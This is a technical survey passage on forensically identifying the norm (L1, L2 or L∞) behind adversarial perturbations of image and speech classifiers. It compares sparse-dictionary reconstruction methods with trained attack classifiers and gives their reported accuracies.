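These tests need the perturbation by itself, so an investigator who has only the altered input x′ must first separate the perturbation from the clean image. Thaker and colleagues separate the two and identify the norm in one calculation. They reconstruct x′ from clean training images and perturbations computed beforehand under each norm, then infer the norm from the perturbations that the reconstruction uses. Their method doesn't require the clean version of x′, but it does require training images, the victim model and an attack algorithm similar to the attacker's.

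### Groups of images and stored attacks

The method builds on sparse recovery, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from a few components. Suppose a clean image is a combination of a few columns of a matrix D, called a dictionary, and the perturbation changes only a few pixels. Under suitable conditions, solving

minimise ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ subject to x′ = Dc + δ

recovers both exactly. L2 and L∞ attacks usually change most pixels, so this result does not cover them. If the investigator knows only that the perturbation has a small L2 norm, the theory guarantees no more than an approximate reconstruction. Thaker and colleagues therefore look for a different kind of sparsity. A perturbation that changes every pixel may still be a combination of a few stored attacks.

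Their model of the altered input is

x′ = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ,

where the columns of Dₛ are clean training images, the columns of Dₐ are PGD perturbations of training images, and cₛ and cₐ hold the coefficients. For the L1 attacks they used SLIDE, the version of PGD that changes many coordinates per step. They grouped the images by class and the attacks by both class and norm, so that one group holds the L2 attacks on threes, for example. For MNIST this gives 10 image groups and 30 attack groups. With 200 columns in each, the dictionaries hold 8,000 columns for images of only 784 pixels. The researchers scaled every column to an L2 norm of 1, so a stored L∞ attack gains no advantage from being longer than the others.

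Ideally, x′ is a combination of columns from only two groups, the image group for the true class and the attack group for that class and the attacker's norm. Any number of columns in these groups may contribute. This pattern is called block sparsity.

The model assumes that each class of clean images lies close to a low-dimensional subspace, so a new image is nearly a weighted sum of a few others in its class. This assumption fits photographs of one face under different lighting well, which is why the researchers tested the method on the Extended YaleB face dataset. It doesn't capture all the ways people write a three, so for MNIST the researchers rely on a weaker claim, that combinations of nearby training images approximate the curved set of digit images piece by piece.

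### Finding the active groups

Ideally, the investigator would find the reconstruction that uses the fewest groups. If exactly one image group and one matching attack group were active, MNIST would offer only 30 pairs to check. Real images do not fit any single pair exactly, however, and 40 groups have about a trillion possible subsets. Thaker and colleagues replace the number of active groups with a convex penalty, the sum of the L2 norms of each group's coefficients:

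minimise Σᵢ ‖cₛ[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂ subject to x′ = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ.

Here i indexes the classes and j indexes the norms. Coefficients of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same group and 7 if they belong to different groups, so the penalty favours reconstructions that use only a few groups.

In practice they also allow some error in the reconstruction. They minimise

½‖x′ − Dₛcₛ − Dₐcₐ‖₂² + λₛ Σᵢ ‖cₛ[i]‖₂ + λₐ Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂,

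where λₛ and λₐ set the strength of the penalties. If these are too large, every coefficient is zero, and if they are too small, too many groups become active. The algorithm lowers them gradually and works with a short list of active groups instead of the full dictionaries:

1. Compute the residual o, the part of x′ that the current reconstruction leaves unexplained.
2. For each group, compute ‖D[k]ᵀo‖₂, which measures how strongly its columns correlate with the residual.
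3. Set λₛ to a fixed fraction of the largest value among the image groups, and λₐ to the same fraction of the largest value among the attack groups.
4. Add the image group and the attack group with those largest values to the active list.
5. Solve the penalised problem with the active groups only, and repeat until no new groups join.

The third and fourth steps follow from the optimality conditions. A group can stay at zero only while its correlation with the residual is at most its λ, so a group above that level has to enter.

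The reconstruction starts empty, so the residual is initially all of x′. The algorithm therefore chooses the first attack group by its correlation with the altered image. Because that image is mostly the clean picture, a faint perturbation has little influence on the choice, though later rounds can shrink the group's coefficients. The algorithm also adds an attack group when the input is clean, so it cannot serve as a detector.

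Once the coefficients are final, the investigator picks the class i whose image group, together with all the attack groups, leaves the smallest residual:

î = argminᵢ ‖x′ − Dₛ[i]cₛ[i] − Dₐcₐ‖₂.

The norm is then the j whose attack group for that class leaves the smallest residual:

ĵ = argminⱼ ‖x′ − Dₛcₛ − Dₐ[î][j]cₐ[î][j]‖₂.

The comparison covers only the three attack groups for class î. If î is the wrong class, all three groups may have zero coefficients, and their residuals then tie. An investigator could set a limit on the residual so that the rule can reject all three norms.

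### The recovery theorem

The right groups can be found only if they give a lower objective value than the alternatives. On MNIST, the image groups for the wrong digits and the attack groups for the wrong norms contain 5,800 columns in total, far more than the 784 needed to span the space, so they can probably reproduce almost any altered image exactly. Thaker and colleagues prove that the convex problem recovers the correct class and norm for every input in the model if and only if the correct groups always achieve a lower minimum objective value than the wrong groups.

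They then give a geometric condition that guarantees this. It uses an angle between a direction v and a set of groups. For each group, take the cosine between v and every one of its m columns, and compute the root mean square of these cosines. The angular distance θ(v, D) is the angle whose cosine is the largest of these values:

θ(v, D) = arccos( maxₖ ‖D[k]ᵀv‖₂ / √m ), with ‖v‖₂ = 1.

The distance is small when some group as a whole points along v or directly against it. The covering radius γ(D) is the largest angular distance from D to any direction in the span of its columns, so it is small when the columns cover every direction in that span well.

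Let D⁺ contain the correct image group and the correct attack group, S be the subspace they span, and D⁻ contain the image groups for other classes and the attack groups for other norms. The method recovers the correct class and norm if

γ(D⁺) < θ(S, D⁻),

where θ(S, D⁻) is the smallest angular distance from any direction in S to the wrong groups. The proof compares costs. Up to a common scale factor, the correct groups can reproduce x′ at a cost of at most ‖x′‖₂/cos γ, while the wrong groups need at least ‖x′‖₂/cos θ. If γ is smaller than θ, the correct groups are cheaper. In their conference slides, Thaker and colleagues put the requirement in words: the subspaces must be well separated, and the columns must be well distributed within the subspaces they span.

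A short calculation suggests that MNIST does not meet this condition. For each direction in S, take the root-mean-square cosine with each of the two correct groups, square both and add them. If S has R dimensions, this sum averages 2/R over any set of R perpendicular directions in S. At least one direction has a sum no larger than the average, so cos γ ≤ √(2/R). With 200 linearly independent columns in each group, R is 400, so cos γ is at most 0.071 and γ is at least 85.9 degrees. The theorem would then require a clean image of a three to have a root-mean-square cosine below 0.071 with the stored eights, but the two digits overlap far more than that because both are white strokes in the middle of a black frame.

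Even if each correct group for the faces spanned only nine dimensions, the limit on the cosine would be 1/3, and photographs of different faces that fill the same frame are likely to exceed it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work when it is not met. A second theorem compares against the wrong groups at a much smaller set of directions, the extreme points of a region defined by the correct groups. The calculation above does not show whether MNIST meets that theorem's condition. Either way, an investigator needs experiments to show that the method works on a given dataset.

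### Whether stored attacks can reproduce a new one

The model also assumes that an attack on a new image is a combination of stored attacks on training images. Thaker and colleagues justify this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves as a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Pᵀx + q. The set of inputs that share the same pattern of active units is called a linear region. For any image in the region, the chain rule gives

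g = P∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and has one entry per class. All the gradients in one region therefore lie in the subspace spanned by the columns of P, which on MNIST has at most ten dimensions. If the training images in the region provide enough different gradients, some weighted sum of them equals the new one. The one-step L2 attack is a scaled copy of the gradient, so it is a weighted sum of stored L2 attacks.

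The researchers state that one training image of the same class in the region is enough, but this is true only in special cases. The entries of ∇L for cross-entropy, the loss they used, always sum to zero. With two classes, this leaves a single direction, so one stored gradient determines the new one up to scale. But the gradient can vary in nine dimensions when there are ten classes, and two images of a three can have quite different gradients if the network's most likely alternative is an eight for one and a five for the other.

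A new image also seems unlikely to share its linear region with any training image, because every unit would have to be in the same state for both images, and the MNIST network has more than 20,000 units in its first layer alone. Thaker and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can train ReLU networks to have large linear regions, but trained their own networks in the ordinary way. Gradients may still be similar in neighbouring regions, in which case the model would hold approximately.

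The argument has a larger gap for L1 and L∞ attacks, because picking the largest coordinate and taking signs are not linear. Suppose two training images have gradients a = (3, 2, −1) and b = (−1, 2, 3), and a new image has the gradient a + b = (2, 4, 2).

| | From a | From b | From a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 direction | (3, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, 3) | (2, 4, 2) |
| L∞ direction | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
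| L1 direction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

The new L2 attack is the sum of the stored L2 attacks. No combination of the stored L∞ attacks gives (1, 1, 1), because in every such combination the first and third entries have opposite signs. The stored L1 attacks don't change the second coordinate, which is the only one the new L1 attack changes.

L∞ attacks can span the whole image space even when the gradients that produce them lie in a low-dimensional subspace. As a gradient turns within a plane, its coordinates generally change sign one at a time, so successive L∞ attacks differ in a single pixel. Once every pixel has flipped, the attacks span the whole image space. Two hundred stored attacks can't cover that space on MNIST, although they may cover the part of it that attacks usually reach.

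The L∞ version of the argument holds when the gradients in a class are nearly parallel, since their signs then mostly agree. The argument is harder to justify for iterative attacks under any norm, because their perturbations mix gradients from every region the attack passes through. The researchers ran PGD on MNIST for 100 steps under L1 and L∞ and 200 under L2. In their slides, they claim that gradient-based attacks on test images are sparse combinations of attacks on training images. The proof supports this for a single L2 step, but for the other attacks it is a hypothesis that such combinations are a good approximation.

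### When the L1 and L2 groups overlap

If a perturbation lies in the span of both the L1 and the L2 attack groups, the penalty determines which group is selected, and the selection may have little to do with the norm. Suppose the L1 group for a class contains two stored attacks, one that raises only the first pixel and one that raises only the second. The L2 group also contains two attacks, which are identical and raise both pixels equally. The new perturbation is (1, 1).

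The L1 group reproduces the perturbation with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of √2. A single L2 column, (0.71, 0.71), would also give a penalty of √2, but the L2 group has two identical columns, and splitting the coefficient between them lowers the penalty to 1. The investigator would therefore name L2. That would be correct if the attacker had followed an L2 constraint with equal gradients at the two pixels, but wrong if a SLIDE attacker had divided an L1 budget between those pixels. If the L2 group had contained a second, very different attack instead of a duplicate, the penalties could have tied.

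The penalty thus favours groups whose attacks resemble one another, which could matter on MNIST because attackers can only brighten its black backgrounds. If the gradient favours brightening at about half of the background pixels, two L∞ attacks on different images would have a cosine of about 0.5 over the background, even if their gradients were otherwise unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.32 for L2 attacks with Gaussian gradients and 0.05 for L1 attacks that brighten a random 5% of the background. The L∞ groups would then incur the smallest penalty when representing a perturbation that brightens pixels throughout the background, as L2 perturbations also do.

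Thaker and colleagues kept their L1 and L2 groups distinct by storing SLIDE attacks, but an L1 attack that only rescales the gradient would still match the L2 group.

### How often the method identified the norm

The experiments used MNIST and Extended YaleB, which contains photographs of 38 people. The table also shows the victim classifier's accuracy under each attack. The last three attacks were not in the dictionary. MIM is the momentum iterative method, and DDN (decoupled direction and norm) is an L2 attack that adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately.

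| Images | Attack | Budget | Classifier accuracy (%) | Norm identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, L∞ | 0.3 | 0.03 | 73.2 |
| MNIST | PGD, L2 | 2 | 44.1 | 46 |
| MNIST | SLIDE, L1 | 10 | 42.0 | 36.6 |
| YaleB | PGD, L∞ | 0.02 | 15.1 | 52 |
| YaleB | PGD, L2 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 76 |
| YaleB | SLIDE, L1 | 15 | 53.7 | 39 |
| MNIST | MIM, L∞ | 0.3 | 0.02 | 79.0 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 2 | 0 | 60.4 |
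| MNIST | DDN, L2 | 2 | 0 | 57.8 |

Guessing among three norms would be right 33.3% of the time. This baseline applies only to accuracy averaged over the norms, because answering "L1" at random for 36.6% of images would also identify 36.6% of the L1 attacks. For PGD and SLIDE, the averages are 51.9% on MNIST and 55.7% on YaleB. Knowing the norm for 28% of the MNIST images, or 34% of the YaleB images, and guessing the rest would give about the same averages. Always recognising L∞ and guessing between L1 and L2 would average 66.7%.

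The test conditions were also favourable, because Thaker and colleagues made the stored attacks and the test attacks with the same kind of algorithm and against the same network. For the faces, their results list an L∞ budget of 0.02 but their description of the set-up gives 0.1, so the strength of that attack is uncertain.

The theory supports L2 best, but on MNIST the method did far better with L∞, so the theory does not predict which norm is easiest to identify. On both datasets, the easiest norm to identify was the one used by the attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy the most. Both L1 results are close to one third, and the L1 attacks left the classifiers with 42% and 54% accuracy, so many of those perturbations did not fool the network.

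Misidentifying the person cannot explain most of the errors in identifying the norm on YaleB. The method identified the right person in 96% of the L1-attacked photographs but the right norm in only 39%, so it must have identified the right person but the wrong norm in at least 57%. By the same reasoning, it identified the right digit but the wrong norm in at least 49% of the L1-attacked MNIST images.

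The stored attacks still account for much of the perturbation. When the researchers removed the attack groups and rebuilt the faces from clean images alone, average accuracy in identifying the person fell from 96.3% to 70.3%. The original network correctly classified 91% of the faces reconstructed with attack groups and 2.3% of those reconstructed without them. A combination of attacks under the wrong norm can evidently remove enough of δ to recover the label, so good denoising is weak evidence that the norm is correct.

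The accuracy for each norm does not show which wrong norms the method chose, which limits what an investigator can conclude from a single verdict. Suppose L1, L2 and L∞ attacks are equally common on MNIST. With the same accuracies, a verdict of L∞ could be right only 38% of the time, if the method labelled every misclassified L1 and L2 image as L∞, or all of the time, if it labelled none of them as L∞.

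The method did better than one might expect on attacks outside the dictionary. It identified L∞ for 79.0% of MIM images, compared with 73.2% for PGD, and L2 for about 59% of the Carlini–Wagner and DDN images, compared with 46% for PGD. Thaker and colleagues think this suggests that combinations of PGD attacks approximate other attacks under the same norm well. The strength of the attacks may also have helped, since Carlini–Wagner and DDN fooled the network on every image and L2 PGD did not. The unseen attacks did not include an L1 attack, so it remains open whether stored SLIDE attacks would match the output of a different L1 algorithm. They also did not include an attack computed on a substitute model, whose gradients could differ from all the stored ones.

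### Stronger attacks and harder labels

Thaker and colleagues also varied the budget ε of the MNIST test attacks while keeping the dictionaries fixed. As ε grew, the method identified the norm more often but the digit less often.

The first effect is expected, because the attack groups have to account for the error in reconstructing the clean image as well as for δ. If this error has an L2 norm of 2, an L2 attack with a budget of 2 is no larger than the error, and one with a budget of 4 is twice as large. The stored columns can keep their original length because only their directions matter, and the coefficients adjust for the difference in size. A larger perturbation also has more influence on which attack group the algorithm adds first.

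A larger perturbation makes the digit harder to recover because it moves x′ further from the images of its true class. Part of the perturbation may then be easier to explain with pieces of another digit than with stored attacks. The pattern is similar at the fixed budgets, where the method recovered the digit from 77.3% of images under the L∞ attack, whose norm was the easiest to identify, and from about 85% to 86% under the L2 and L1 attacks.

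The norm is harder to identify from a smaller perturbation, and a careful attacker uses the smallest one that works. Testing on attacks with a large budget would therefore overstate how well the method works in practice. A more realistic test would use the smallest budgets that still fool the classifier, and dictionaries built at a different budget from the test attacks.

### Replacing the image dictionary with a generative model

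In 2023 the same researchers replaced the dictionary of clean images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network G that turns a short vector of numbers z into a realistic image. The altered input then becomes

x′ = G(z) + Dₐcₐ.

The investigator searches for the z and the attack coefficients that together reproduce x′, with the same kind of group penalty on cₐ. Finding the z that generates a given image is called GAN inversion. A GAN can represent curved sets of images, so this approach doesn't need the assumption that each class lies near a linear subspace, an assumption that is unrealistic for complex datasets.

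The change makes the optimisation harder. With fixed dictionaries the problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, but a search over z can get stuck at a worse solution. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm converges at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. They also report experiments on several datasets that do not fit linear subspaces.

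Fast convergence alone does not make the norm identifiable. The attack side of the model is still a weighted sum of stored perturbations, so the difficulty with signs and largest coordinates remains, and the L1 and L2 groups still overlap. The attack groups must also still account for any fine texture the GAN fails to reproduce.

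## Identifying the attack with trained classifiers

Researchers can also identify an attack by generating thousands of attacked images, labelling each with the attack that produced it, and training a neural network to predict the label. This approach doesn't require a model of how images and perturbations combine. An investigator can then classify a new input without the clean image and, in most cases, without the victim model. Maini, Chen and colleagues train such a network on perturbation types for a defence called PROTECTOR, but in most studies the labels name an algorithm, such as PGD or DeepFool. Those studies are relevant to norm identification mainly where they include the same algorithm under more than one norm.

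### Estimating the perturbation first

Most of these systems subtract an estimate x̂ of the clean image from x′, then classify the difference. The difference still contains the errors in x̂, but a classifier trained on such differences can learn to ignore errors that occur under every attack.

Nicholson and Emanuele obtain x̂ by compressing x′ as a JPEG and decompressing it. Compression discards fine detail, including much of a typical perturbation, so subtracting x̂ from x′ gives a rough estimate of δ, which they call a fingerprint. They compared JPEG with compressed sensing, which keeps a random sample of the pixels and rebuilds the image from a few patterns that fit those pixels.

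The attacks all targeted an undefended ResNet50. They were FGSM, PGD and Square under L∞, PGD under L2, and a universal patch (one patch that works on many images). Each attack except the patch was run at four budgets, and each budget counted as a separate class, for 17 classes in total. The images came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A second ResNet50 was trained on about 124,000 successful attacks to identify the class of each.

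Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network G to produce x̂. They left out skip connections, which copy a layer's input forward unchanged, so that the perturbation could not pass straight through. Their system, REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning), minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

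- a reconstruction loss, the L1 distance between G(x′) and the clean image x, with a weight of 0.01;
- a feature loss, the L2 distance between the features that VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes from the two images, with a weight of 0.1;
- an image-classification loss, which penalises G if a classifier trained on clean images labels G(x′) differently from x, with a weight of 1;
- an attack-recognition loss, which penalises wrong answers from a ResNet18 that receives both x′ and the difference x′ − G(x′), also with a weight of 1.

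The ResNet18 sorts images into six classes: clean, PGD under L∞, Carlini–Wagner under L2, Carlini–Wagner under L∞, DeepFool, and a patch attack bounded in L∞. The L∞ budgets were 4, 8 and 16 levels. Souri's group attacked four victim architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images.

*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger collection, the Adversarial Identification Dataset (AID). It covers 13 attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, with 4,000 training images and 800 test images for each pair of attack and classifier, or 187,200 images in total. Nine attacks have an L∞ bound: PGD, its close relative BIM, FGSM, DeepFool, two universal perturbations, Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise and contrast reduction. The other four, Carlini–Wagner, NewtonFool, Boundary and additive Gaussian noise, have an L2 bound. To estimate the clean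 image, *PRAT* combined convolutional layers, which capture local patterns, with attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image. A classifier then received features from both x′ and the estimated perturbation.

The two-stage approach also works on sound. In *AdvEst*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that make a speaker-identification system name the wrong person. Ordinary speech denoisers target environmental noise, so the researchers trained a conditional GAN, a network that learns to turn an attacked recording into a realistic clean one. They generated about 190,000 successful attacks on VoxCeleb2 recordings for training.

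The table compares percentage accuracy in identifying the attack. For CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and AID, the classifier received both x′ and the perturbation.

| Data | From x′ alone | With estimated δ | With true δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, JPEG | 54.8 | 85.1 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, REDRL | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, REDRL | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet, AID | 73.2 | 80.1 | not reported |
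| VoxCeleb2 speech | 92.2 | 96.3 | 96.3 |

An estimate helps only if the method suits the task. Compressed sensing gave 55.4% on Imagenette, no better than x′ alone, though the result for x′ alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points across four training runs. On AID, a Wiener filter, a classical denoising method, gave 67.6%, below the 73.2% that the best ordinary classifier achieved without any estimate.

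### What the estimates contain

A classifier can do well with an inaccurate estimate of δ. Ambati and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.55 decibels between the reconstructed and clean images, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6.7 levels per coordinate. If the L2 budgets in AID, which run from 1 to 10, refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change in a 224 × 224 image is at most 0.7 levels for the smallest budget and 6.6 for the largest. Many of the estimated L2 perturbations therefore probably consist mostly of reconstruction error. The researchers' pictures of the estimates often show the outline of the object. The classifier still gained about seven percentage points from the estimates, so they must make some trace of the attack easier to find.

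In REDRL, the attack-recognition loss trains G as well as the classifier. G can therefore lower the total loss by making the estimated perturbation, x′ − G(x′), easier to classify, even if this makes it a less accurate estimate of the true perturbation δ. On Tiny ImageNet, the system recognised 75.3% of DeepFool images from the estimated perturbation but only 64.0% from the true one. Effective sparsity and the rest of the norm profile may therefore not describe the attacker's perturbation when they are measured on an estimate trained this way.

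The reconstructions themselves can still be useful. On CIFAR-10, they raised a ResNet50's accuracy on PGD-attacked images from 2.1% to 90.9% without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

Joshi and colleagues estimated perturbations with a denoiser trained without an attack-recognition loss. A classifier trained and tested on these estimates reached 90.8%, less than one that used the attacked recordings directly. Training on true perturbations and testing on estimates raised the figure to 96.3%. The classifier trained on estimates may have done worse because it learned features of the denoiser's errors that did not carry over to new recordings.

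Researchers could easily try the same change on images, since anyone who generates the attacks has the true δ for every training example. It might work less well with JPEG, whose errors are probably much larger relative to the perturbation.

### Classifying without an estimate

Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, classify x′ directly, using very few training examples. Their method, SimCat, uses SimCLR, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for different crops and colourings of the same picture. They keep this network fixed and train only a linear classifier on the 2,048 numbers it outputs for each image. The training problem is convex, and each attack class adds only 2,049 parameters, which helps to explain why a handful of examples can be enough.

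On ImageNet, SimCat classified attacks into eight threat models: PGD under L2, PGD under L∞, Carlini–Wagner under L2, a JPEG-based attack with an L∞ bound, two attacks that limit a learned measure of perceptual distance, an attack that shifts pixels, and an attack that changes colours. It was right for 40.7% of test images with 25 examples of each threat model and 27.1% with five, compared with 12.5% by chance. The same linear method applied to features from an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier was about 12 percentage points less accurate with 25 examples and 8 points less accurate with five.

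Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, looked for traces of the attack inside the victim network. Their system, DeClaW, needs access to that network and works as follows:

1. Record the 40,960 values that enter the last batch-normalisation layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier when it processes x′.
2. Standardise each value with the mean and standard deviation of its channel on natural images.
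3. Count and add up the unusually low and unusually high values, and compare their histogram with the one for natural images.
4. Give the resulting 176 measurements to a small neural network, which names the attack.

The attacks were two versions of Auto-PGD that maximise different losses, PGD, BIM, FGM (the fast gradient method), Carlini–Wagner under L2, DeepFool, NewtonFool, Square, a Wasserstein attack, and one that shifts and rotates the image. DeClaW's reported accuracy of 93.5% is for groups of attacks. The researchers merged any two attacks that the network confused more than 25% of the time, then merged any groups that overlapped. One group contained six attacks: one version of Auto-PGD, Square, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, NewtonFool and the Wasserstein attack. Merging raised average accuracy by 21%, so accuracy on individual attacks was considerably lower.

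### Pairs that differ only in the norm

Moayeri and Feizi ran the most direct test of norm identification on images. They attacked SVHN, a set of 32 × 32 photographs of house numbers, using PGD with an L2 budget of 1 or an L∞ budget of 8/255. They then used the linear classifier to predict which of the two attacks had produced x′, a task where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training examples per norm | SimCLR features (%) | Ordinary classifier features (%) |
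|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 64.1 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 70.9 | 54.6 |
| 25 | 77.1 | 56.1 |
| 50 | 81.5 | 61.9 |

With SimCLR features, accuracy was still rising at 50 examples, so more examples might raise it further. But the classifier may have learned partly to recognise longer perturbations, because an L∞ perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, compared with at most 1 for the L2 attack. Also testing L∞ budgets of about 4/255 and 5/255 would show how much of the accuracy depends on length, because perturbations that change every coordinate by those amounts have L2 norms of 0.87 and 1.09.

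The Imagenette experiment also includes PGD under both norms. A correct class prediction also gives the correct norm, so the classifier's overall accuracy is a lower limit on its accuracy for the norm. Given the true perturbation, it misclassified only 0.6% of the test images. If the 17 classes are equally common, 23.5% of the test images have an L2 attack, so the classifier must have identified the norm correctly for at least 97% of the L2 attacks.

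The same reasoning gives much looser bounds for the JPEG estimates. An investigator who always answered "L∞" would be right about 71% of the time, because 12 of the 17 classes use L∞. The JPEG classifier misclassified about 15% of images. If all of these errors were L2 attacks mistaken for L∞ attacks, it would have named the right norm for only 36% of the L2 attacks, but if it had confused only budgets or algorithms, it would have named the right norm every time. Nicholson and Emanuele found that PGD under L2 led to more mistakes than the L∞ attacks.

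The strength of the perturbations may explain that difficulty. In a 224 × 224 colour image, L2 budgets from 0.25 to 2 allow a root-mean-square change of 0.16 to 1.3 levels, while FGSM changes nearly every coordinate by 1 to 8 levels. Most of the L2 attacks were therefore fainter than the weakest FGSM attack, and JPEG errors could easily hide them. When the researchers added L2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy on perturbations estimated with JPEG fell from 85.1% to 72.1%, and the classifier tended to misclassify all L2 attacks except those with the largest budgets. Accuracy on the true perturbations was still 97.2%.

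REDRL includes Carlini–Wagner under L2 and L∞. The table gives the percentage of each attack that the system named correctly.

| Data | Norm | From x′ alone | With estimated δ | With true δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 33.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | L2 | 28.0 | 66.3 | 96.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | L∞ | 24.2 | 57.7 | 92.7 |

These figures are again lower limits on how often the system identified the norm correctly, because labelling an L∞ Carlini–Wagner image as PGD gets the algorithm wrong but the norm right. When the system used estimates on CIFAR-10, it can have given the L2 Carlini–Wagner label to at most 25.9% of the L∞ Carlini–Wagner images. The classifier could also have relied on the effects of the number of steps or the learning rate, since Souri and colleagues ran the L2 version for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and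 the L∞ version for 100 steps with a rate of 0.005.

The feature and image-classification losses helped REDRL recognise both the L2 and L∞ versions. Without them, it recognised 84.2% of the L2 attacks and 63.3% of the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. A better reconstruction, or one that suits the classifier better, can therefore make the two easier to tell apart. On Tiny ImageNet, classification of this pair was still 30 to 35 points less accurate with the estimated perturbations than with the true ones. Souri's group attribute the lower overall accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to its more varied images, which are harder to reconstruct.

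None of these image studies lists an L1 attack, so they do not test whether a classifier can tell L1 attacks from L2 attacks. According to the earlier sections, this pair is the hardest to separate when the L1 attacker only rescales the gradient.

### L1 and L2 attacks on speech

In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) classified eight attacks, including an L1 attack, directly from the recordings, without a denoiser. Overall accuracy was 86.5% with the LightResNet34 architecture and 84.8% with ECAPA-TDNN.

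| Attack | Norm | LightResNet34 (%) | ECAPA-TDNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞ | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| PGD | L2 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| PGD | L1 | 91.7 | 74.4 |
| Iterative fast gradient method | L2 | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| Fast gradient method | L2 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

Both networks most often confused PGD under L1 with PGD under L2. ECAPA-TDNN recognised the L2 version more often than LightResNet34 did, but the L1 version less often. The gap on L1 was larger, so ECAPA-TDNN's average for the pair was slightly lower (64.2% compared with 66.9%). The two networks seem to differ mainly in how often they predict L1 when the evidence is unclear.

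This preference affects how far an investigator can trust a verdict. Suppose PGD attacks under L1 and L2 are equally common and LightResNet34 errs on them only by confusing one with the other. A verdict of L2 would then be right 84% of the time, but a verdict of L1 only 61% of the time, even though the network correctly classifies 92% of the L1 attacks.

The confusion could arise if the L1 attack only rescales the gradient, since each step would then have the same direction as an L2 step. Joshi and colleagues describe PGD as an iterative method that normalises its output at each step to respect the norm bound, which is consistent with their L1 attack working this way but does not confirm it. With a concentrated L1 attack such as SLIDE, the same networks might separate the norms easily.

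Removing the speech only partly helped. In *AdvEst*, the classifier mistook far fewer L2 PGD attacks for L1 attacks when it received estimated perturbations instead of the recordings. But L1 PGD was the only attack it recognised less often, and Joshi and colleagues say that L1 and L2 PGD remained hard to distinguish. Accuracy exceeded 92% for all the other attacks. The abstract includes Carlini–Wagner among the attacks behind the overall figure of 96%, but according to the description of the experiments, it was used only in tests on unknown attacks.

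In those tests, the classifier had to decide whether two recordings contained the same attack. The results provide further evidence about the norm, because the unknown attacks were Carlini–Wagner under L0, L2 and L∞. If the test counted these as three separate attacks, matching two unknown attacks meant deciding whether they used the same norm. The equal error rate, at which false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, was 29.0% with estimated perturbations and 26.2% with true ones, compared with 50% for guessing. For pairs of known attacks, it was about 5% with either kind of perturbation. The classifier had apparently learned something about norms that carried over to a new algorithm, but not enough to judge a pair of recordings reliably.

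### When the algorithm stands in for the norm

A classifier trained on AID can give the right norm without learning anything general about norms. Each algorithm in the dataset has one norm, so recognising the Boundary attack is enough to answer "L2". An attacker can break this link by running PGD with an L2 bound. The classifier has seen PGD only under L∞, so it may label the new image PGD because of a feature both versions share, or assign it to one of the L2 attacks because of the perturbation's shape. The reported accuracy of 80.1% does not show which is more likely.

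AID's classifier also confused attacks with different norms, most often mixing up DeepFool, which has an L∞ bound in the dataset, with NewtonFool and Carlini–Wagner, which have L2 bounds. Ambati and colleagues attribute this to how faint the three perturbations are and how closely they depend on the image. Similar strength can evidently affect a classifier's output more than a difference in norm. The six attacks that DeClaW merged include the same three algorithms, although the paper's list gives a norm only for Carlini–Wagner.

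DeClaW distinguished PGD from BIM. Both take the same kind of step under L∞, so the small network may have relied on differences in settings such as the number of steps, the step size or a random start. These differences are useful evidence about an attacker's software, but they are a distraction when identifying the norm, because the attacker can change them without changing the norm.

To train a norm classifier, a researcher could relabel the data by norm and include each algorithm under every norm it supports. The 2024 speech data are closest to this design, with PGD and Carlini–Wagner each under three norms. AID would need an L1 class and L2 versions of attacks such as PGD, BIM and FGSM.

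### Weak and unfamiliar attacks

Attack strength affects every method here. On AID, the classifier recognised 74.9% of FGSM attacks at a budget of 2 levels and 94.5% at 16. Nicholson and Emanuele also found more errors at smaller budgets. They checked whether the classifier could be relying on two simpler clues, the amount of image distortion and the victim's wrong labels. A plot of mean squared error against SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, showed no obvious clusters by attack, and PGD and Square led the victim to similar wrong labels.

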